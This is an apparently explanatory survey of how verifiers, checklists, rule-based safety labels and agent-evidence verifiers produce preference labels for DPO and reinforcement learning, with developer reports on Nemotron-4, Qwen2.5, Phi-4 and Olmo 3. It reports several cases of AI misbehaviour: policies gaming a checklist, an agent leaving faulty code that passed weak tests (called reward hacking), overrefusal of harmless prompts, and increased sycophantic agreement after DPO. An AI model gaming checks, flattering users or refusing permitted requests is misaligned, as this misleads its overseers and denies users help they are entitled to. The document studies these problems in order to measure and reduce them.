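A factual question can have a reference answer, but correct replies may word it differently. For example, "the Peace of Westphalia" and "the treaties signed at Münster and Osnabrück in 1648" mean the same thing, but a string comparison would not match them. Developers therefore often use a language model to compare the reply with the reference answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a grader of this kind for science questions.

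In Majumdar's terms, the reference supplies the information missing from the prompt. But a model decides whether the reply matches the reference, so the label is not purely rule-based. In *KCSAT-ML*, GPT-5 judged such matches almost perfectly for mathematics answers, but that does not show how well it would judge a paragraph that contains the right answer and two wrong ones.

### Checklists and rubrics

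Code can test only some of the requirements in many instructions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the list by reading responses of varying quality from smaller models and describing the ways a response could fail. It also gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. The resulting dataset covers 130,000 instructions from WildChat.

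For each instruction, the policy writes two responses. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each response 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, and the method averages these scores. If the model is confident that code can check an item exactly, it also writes a program that returns 0 or 100, and the item's final score is the average of the program's score and the model's average score. The response with the higher weighted average over all items is preferred, and DPO trains on the 40% of pairs whose responses differ most on at least one item.

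On a checklist item with a program, a response that passes scores at least 50 and one that fails scores at most 50. The judge's scores therefore cannot put a failing response ahead of a passing one on that item, but they can do so in the weighted average over the whole checklist. Suppose three items have equal weight and only the first has a program. Response A passes the program and scores 90, 50 and 50, while response B fails it and scores 20, 95 and 95. B averages 70 against A's 63 and becomes the chosen response, despite failing the only exact test. The paper defines an acceptable response as one that meets every requirement on its checklist, but the weighted average does not enforce this.

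The experiments used offline DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The IFEval columns give the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, with and without lightly cleaning the response first. InFoBench breaks instructions into separate requirements.

| Source of labels | IFEval, cleaned (%) | IFEval, strict (%) | InFoBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
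| Reward model (Skywork) | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Judge scoring four fixed qualities | 71.5 | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Judge giving one overall score | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, because the same judge scored the responses with a nearly identical prompt. Checklists were better by 8 points on InFoBench and by about 4 on both versions of IFEval. The checklist method adds both the checklist and the programs, so this comparison can't show how much the programs contributed. Each method also chose its own 40% of pairs, so the training pairs differ as well as their labels.

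The claim in the paper's title holds less well on open-ended chat. On AlpacaEval, the Skywork reward model beat checklists by a large margin. On strict IFEval, checklists only matched the starting model's score, while every other kind of label lowered it.

Policies can exploit a checklist too. In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The remedy was to add an item to every checklist on whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. The judge scores this item, so the protection depends on the judge.

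Scoring also takes a lot of compute. With five items, a pair needs 250 scores from a 72-billion-parameter model, and online DPO would need new scores at every update.

A rubric is a more general list of criteria, and it can give partial credit. In Rule-Based Rewards, a 2024 method for safety training, a language model estimates the probability that a response meets each criterion, and fitted weights combine these probabilities into a reward. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) points out that the rules are explicit but the model's decision about each one remains opaque. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method that derives criteria from preferred and rejected responses. Such criteria can make the reasons for a preference easier to read, but they can also carry over any bias in the original preferences.

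### Safety labels from written rules

Lyu and Rahmani replaced the judge's overall verdict with a fixed set of rules. Their preference pairs cover requests on topics such as chemistry, privacy or self-harm, where a model may answer a dangerous request or refuse a harmless one.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first labels the prompt and the responses with one of ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes. The attributes include whether the prompt asks for a specific method, whether it is about a historical event, and whether a response is a refusal. Each prompt gets one set of labels, which applies to all its responses. Eight written rules then turn the attributes into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. If the verdicts are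 equal or no rule applies, there is no pair.

Take a prompt about a historical event on a sensitive topic, with one response that answers it and one that refuses.

| Does the prompt ask for a method or steps? | Verdict on the answer | Verdict on the refusal | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | The answer |
| Yes | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | The refusal |

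A single attribute reverses the label, and a language model assigns that attribute.

The group used Z3, an SMT solver, to confirm that two rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same response, and that every rule can apply to some combination of attributes. Of the 5,120 possible combinations, 476 match no rule. These checks rule out contradictions, but they do not test whether the rules are sensible or the attributes correct. For example, when a prompt asks for a method on a sensitive topic, the rules count any substantive answer as harmful, even one that offers a safe alternative, because no attribute records the difference.

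Six people labelled the attributes of 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers with the most common human answer. The model was right 94% of the time about whether a prompt asks for a specific method, but only 76% of the time about whether it asks for explicit steps. In all 43 errors on steps, the model said that the prompt asked for them when it did not. If the prompt does not ask for a method either, such an error can cause a justified answer to be labelled "harmful compliance" and teach the policy to refuse.

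For eight of the 200 prompts, the model replied with a refusal or a supportive message instead of a usable description. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm. A method that drops such cases would lose over a third of that group, where good labels matter most. Nobody checked the response attributes against human judgement.

Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on 443 pairs, once with the rule-based labels and once with labels from the same Llama model acting as a judge. The judge's prompt described each rule in one sentence. The judge's labels matched the rule-based ones on 350 pairs and reversed the other 93. Another model had generated all the responses beforehand, so this was offline DPO.

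| Refusals (%) | Rule-based labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones | 40.5 | 45.6 |
| Toxic prompts | 85.0 | 84.8 |

The policy trained on rule-based labels refused about 67 fewer of the 1,319 harmless prompts, with no detectable change on toxic ones. The 95% interval for the difference on harmless prompts is 4.7 to 5.5 percentage points, but it covers only variation between five training runs on the same data. A pattern search of the first 400 characters of each response identified the refusals, so the result does not show whether the extra answers were helpful or safe.

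The comparison is also limited because it used pairs selected with the rule-based labeller and none selected with the judge. Lyu and Rahmani therefore say that the result is not a general comparison of the two labelling methods. They also designed the comparison after seeing the results of their main experiment.

Rules compute these labels from attributes that are not themselves rule-based. Anyone with the stored attributes can recompute a label exactly and see which attribute assignment led to it, which is not possible with a single verdict from a judge. But if a label is wrong because an attribute is wrong, recomputing it from that attribute gives the same wrong label.

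### Agents that gather evidence

When an agent operates a computer, a verifier can check the results on the computer as well as the agent's text. For example, if the task was to save a note, the verifier can look for the file. *VeriCUA* describes a verifier that does this after the agent has finished. A language model inspects the apps and folders, lists the requirements, and chooses what to examine, such as a screenshot, a file or a database. A fixed procedure then combines the findings into success, failure or no decision.

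The procedure can use the agent's statement that it saved the note to decide where to look, but not to confirm anything. On a live machine, one reading of stored data, such as the file, can confirm that a requirement was met, but refuting this takes two separate checks. The software rejects any finding that does not cite an inspection that took place.

The table compares this verifier with a model that judges the agent's recorded run and with a checking program that a model writes for each task. All three used the same underlying model. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier accepts.

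| Benchmark | Judge: false positives (%) | Generated program: false positives (%) | VeriCUA: false positives (%) | VeriCUA: runs decided (%) | VeriCUA: accuracy when decided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4 | 16.9 | 7.7 | 82 | 95.1 |
| OSWorld | 27.9 | 25.9 | 13.9 | 78 | 88.7 |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 70 | 91.6 |

Part of VeriCUA's advantage comes from abstaining, since a run it leaves undecided cannot be a false positive. Abstaining would be valuable for DPO on hard tasks. On ScienceBoard, where the figures imply that agents succeeded on about 24% of runs, 57% of the runs the judge accepted had failed, compared with 23% of those VeriCUA accepted. These percentages approximate the share of chosen responses that would be wrong. Undecided runs should not be used as rejected responses, though, because some of them succeeded.

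The verifier still depends on a model's judgement when it writes the requirements, decides what an observation proves, or compares meanings. When the verifier has only a recording and the evidence is inconclusive, Sun, Yu and colleagues use a judge's first impression as the verdict. This happened on 23% of runs from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The labels for those runs come entirely from a judge, so a DPO trainer could leave them out.

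*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also separates the investigation from the verdict. One language model derives the requirements from the task alone, without access to the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot weaken them. Other models propose checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then assigns one of five verdicts, from verified to refuted.

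The verifier was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using five recorded runs for each of its 89 command-line tasks. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs, so only those could yield a DPO pair. The verifier ranked a successful run first on 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for a method that scores the recorded text using the same model. Ties may inflate the verifier's result, because a task counts as a success if any of the top-ranked runs succeeded, and five verdicts tie more easily than fine-grained scores.

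The six failures show how such a verifier could mislabel pairs. On two tasks, it verified a failed run because it relied on files the agent had left behind. On two others, it refuted the only successful run because it read one clause of the task too literally. On the last two, it could not run the decisive checks.

The verifier also found a fault that the benchmark's tests had missed. One program had to compute an eigenvector, and the correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a matrix on which the program failed. Sun, Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking. It could equally be a careless numerical error, though the agent had seen a similar failure in its own stress test and left the faulty code in place.

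Neither project's experiments use the verdicts to label DPO pairs. VeriCUA measures agreement with reference labels and proposes training as a later use. Agent-as-a-Verifier selects among finished runs and gives an agent feedback while it works. The feedback raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 63 to 73 out of 87, but made runs take about ten times as long. Online DPO with a batch of 64 tasks and 8 runs per task would need 512 investigations per update.

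## What developers report about their own models

Technical reports show how developers use verifier labels in practice, but their scores are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The developer picks the benchmarks and tunes each stage until it helps. Each stage also starts from the previous stage's model and usually adds new data, so a gain after DPO does not show what another method would have achieved from the same point. Few reports include a run that leaves a stage out.

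None of the DPO stages described in detail below is online, because the developers built their preference pairs before DPO training began.

### Nemotron-4 and Qwen2.5

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes preference labels from several sources. Some prompts had an answer key, as in GSM8K and MATH, or a constraint that a Python program could test. For these, the team labeled a correct response as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. For most prompts, which had neither, the team first had a language model compare the responses, then switched to its own reward model. On a set of hard chat pairs, the reward model picked the better response 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model.

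After fine-tuning, NVIDIA ran DPO on 160,000 pairs, then three rounds of its own method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), on 300,000 pairs. DPO keeps widening the margin between two responses, whereas RPO trains the model towards a margin that matches the gap between the responses' reward-model scores.

| Score (%) | Fine-tuned | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
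| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO added about eight problems on GSM8K and one on HumanEval. During DPO, the chosen responses became less likely along with the rejected ones, and long training improved some benchmarks but worsened others. NVIDIA added a likelihood term to limit this, much as Pang's group did. Setting $\beta$ between 0.0003 and 0.003 may have contributed to the overfitting. At $\beta = 0.001$, the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have to differ by 1,000 before the margin reaches 1, so the weight the loss gives each pair hardly falls during training. RPO's gains were larger, but it also had more pairs and started from the DPO model, so they do not prove that its loss is better.

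Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a separate training stage that uses verifier labels. The team sampled the fine-tuned model's responses to new queries in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following. It checked them by running programs and matching answers, then paired responses that passed with responses that failed. After human and automated review, about 150,000 pairs remained, and the team trained on them in a single pass of DPO.

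GRPO came next, but it used a reward model that scored qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. Alibaba says it divided the stages this way because reward models have trouble evaluating tasks with standard answers. The verifier labels still influenced GRPO somewhat, because the team added the DPO pairs to the reward model's training data. Alibaba gives no scores from before and after DPO in its description of the two stages, so the benefit of those pairs is unknown.

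### Phi-4's search for decisive tokens

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) illustrates how success can depend on a single token, using a MATH problem that GPT-4o solved 31% of the time. The team took one correct solution and sampled 529 completions after each token. A few tokens changed the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. One of them lowered it, but DPO on the whole solution would have reinforced that token too, because the final answer was correct.

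For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the team built DPO pairs from such tokens. Its method, pivotal token search, works as follows:

1. Take a question with an answer key or a test suite, and keep it if the model solves it between 20% and 80% of the time.
2. Take a full solution, and estimate the chance of success before and after a stretch of it by sampling completions from both points and checking them.
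3. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, drop the stretch. Otherwise, cut it in two and test each half, down to single tokens.
4. For each token that remains, use the question and the text before the token as the prompt. Pair a next token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it.

Suppose a solution to $3/(x+1) = 2/(x-1)$ opens with "To remove the fractions here, we cross" before going on to cross-multiply. That opening is eight tokens, counting the comma.

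| Tokens written so far | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The chance rises by 0.30 over this stretch, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the search cuts the stretch in two. The first four tokens add only 0.02, so it drops them. It then halves the last four twice and ends at "cross", which alone raises the chance from 0.56 to 0.80.

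Suppose the only other likely next token is "multiply", which starts a longer method that succeeds 40% of the time. If the model writes "cross" 40% of the time and "multiply" 60%, the chance of success before the token is $0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.40 = 0.56$. The prompt for the pair ends at "we", the chosen response is "cross" and the rejected response is "multiply". Both methods are valid, but the chosen token starts the one that this model carries out more reliably, as in an example that Microsoft gives.

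The search can miss pivotal tokens whose effects cancel. If one token raises the chance of success by 0.3 and another in the same stretch lowers it by 0.3, the search drops both. Microsoft writes that the search finds only pivotal tokens, but this holds only if the estimates are exact. Noise would let some other tokens pass the threshold by luck, as with the success rates for single steps in mathematics.

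Just over half of the roughly 250,000 pairs came from multiple-choice questions. A model guessing among four options is right often enough for a question to pass step 1. The token that names the option would then look decisive, and the pair would teach the model the answer rather than how to reach it.

Microsoft followed this with a second round of DPO on about 850,000 pairs of whole responses. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 wrote the responses, and GPT-4o judged them. Unusually, the report also gives scores for a model trained without the token pairs.

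| Score (%) | Fine-tuned | Token pairs only | Judge pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

In mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the token pairs. In code, judge pairs alone did almost as well, about one problem short. The two sets of pairs differ in prompts, number and length as well as labels. Microsoft also doesn't report a run with verifier labels on whole solutions, so it is unclear from these scores whether the token search was worth its many extra completions.

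### DPO and then reinforcement learning on a small model

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, used verifier labels twice, first for DPO and then as a reward. The Microsoft team sampled about eight solutions per question. An answer checker labelled them, and GPT-4o-mini rechecked those the checker rejected. The team first trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model in two stages on the correct solutions, which came mostly from DeepSeek-R1, and then used the incorrect ones as rejected responses in DPO.

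| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| After the first stage on correct solutions | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| After the second stage | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| After DPO | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

On MATH-500, DPO added 4.3 points and reinforcement learning added 1.0, but little room was left by then. On GPQA, reinforcement learning helped more. On AIME, each added about two problems out of 30. (The paper describes its scores as averages of three runs, but three runs on 30 problems cannot average 57.5%.)

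Xu, Peng and colleagues also credit DPO with a large rise in pass@k on AIME. Their curves compare the DPO model with the original one, so the rise includes the effect of both earlier stages. The comparison does not show whether DPO itself let the model solve new problems.

The team added reinforcement learning because it wanted the model to learn online, and DPO works from a fixed dataset. Online DPO would also have allowed this, but the team did not try it.

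The version of GRPO that the team settled on resembles DPO. On hard problems, the team sometimes needed 128 responses to get a single success. It kept every success and an equal number of failures, with rewards of +1 and −1, so a problem with a single success supplied one right and one wrong response, as it would for DPO.

### Verifiers as rewards in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI's *Tülu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the training stage after fine-tuning and DPO. The institute used the same order in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), where it trained the 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO on GSM8K, MATH and instructions with constraints. Both projects used a language model's judgements to label their DPO pairs, so they used verifiers mainly in reinforcement learning.

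In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the order but labelled the DPO pairs for Olmo 3 Think, the institute's reasoning model, without a verifier or judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The team had found that further fine-tuning on the stronger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but pairing those responses with much poorer ones made them useful again. Such pairs give little information about correctness, which fits the results of *Decomposing the Delta*.

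The developers introduced verifiers afterwards, in a modified GRPO stage with about 105,000 prompts. Rewards came from an answer checker, unit tests and constraint-checking functions, and from a judge for general chat. The developers later extended the 32-billion-parameter model's run and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Score (%) | 7B, fine-tuned | 7B, DPO | 7B, final | 32B, fine-tuned | 32B, DPO | 32B, 750 steps of RL | 32B, 2,300 steps of RL |
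|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the improvement on LiveCodeBench, so it did more than adjust style. It lowered the IFEval score, which reinforcement learning then raised well above its earlier level. Part of that rise reflects practice on similar tasks, since the training prompts included constraints from IFEval. Another 15,000 prompts came from OMEGA's own training set, so AIME is a better test of general mathematical ability. The longer run raised the larger model's AIME score a good deal. The team stopped that run for lack of compute while scores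 were still rising, so reinforcement learning can probably add more than the table shows.

Ettinger and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning brought larger gains when it started from the DPO model than when it started straight after fine-tuning. This is better evidence for keeping a DPO stage than the scores in the table, because it compares two starting points. However, the DPO stage used pairs of strong and weak responses, so the comparison does not test verifier-labelled pairs.

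Slow response generation gives developers a reason to prepare DPO pairs in advance. When the 32-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning, its responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The training GPUs spent 75% of their time waiting for responses, even with 20 machines generating them and 8 training. The GPUs would have had the same wait with online DPO.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, the team used DPO partly to control length. It added multi-turn conversations and adjusted the preference pairs to favour concise answers. Reinforcement learning then improved performance while the answers stayed short.

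The institute released the model from every stage, so outsiders can look for effects that its own benchmarks might miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing too readily with the user) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs of strong and weak responses raised the rate more than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

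### Whether DPO stays in the pipeline

Qwen2.5, Tülu 3, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and Olmo 3 all used DPO before reinforcement learning, while Phi-4 stopped after DPO. How verifiers were used changed more than the order of these stages. Qwen2.5 used a verifier to label DPO pairs and a reward model to provide the rewards for GRPO. A year later, Olmo 3 used verifiers for reinforcement learning rewards but not to build its DPO pairs.

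Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent open reasoning projects used no preference training, such as DPO, and some used only fine-tuning. They trained their own Olmo 3 RL-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, although they built it for research on that method and not as their main model.

Olmo 3 is the newest of these pipelines and dates from December 2025, so practice may have changed since. All of these developers publish their model weights, and their choices don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use DPO before reinforcement learning, or at all, in their leading closed models.
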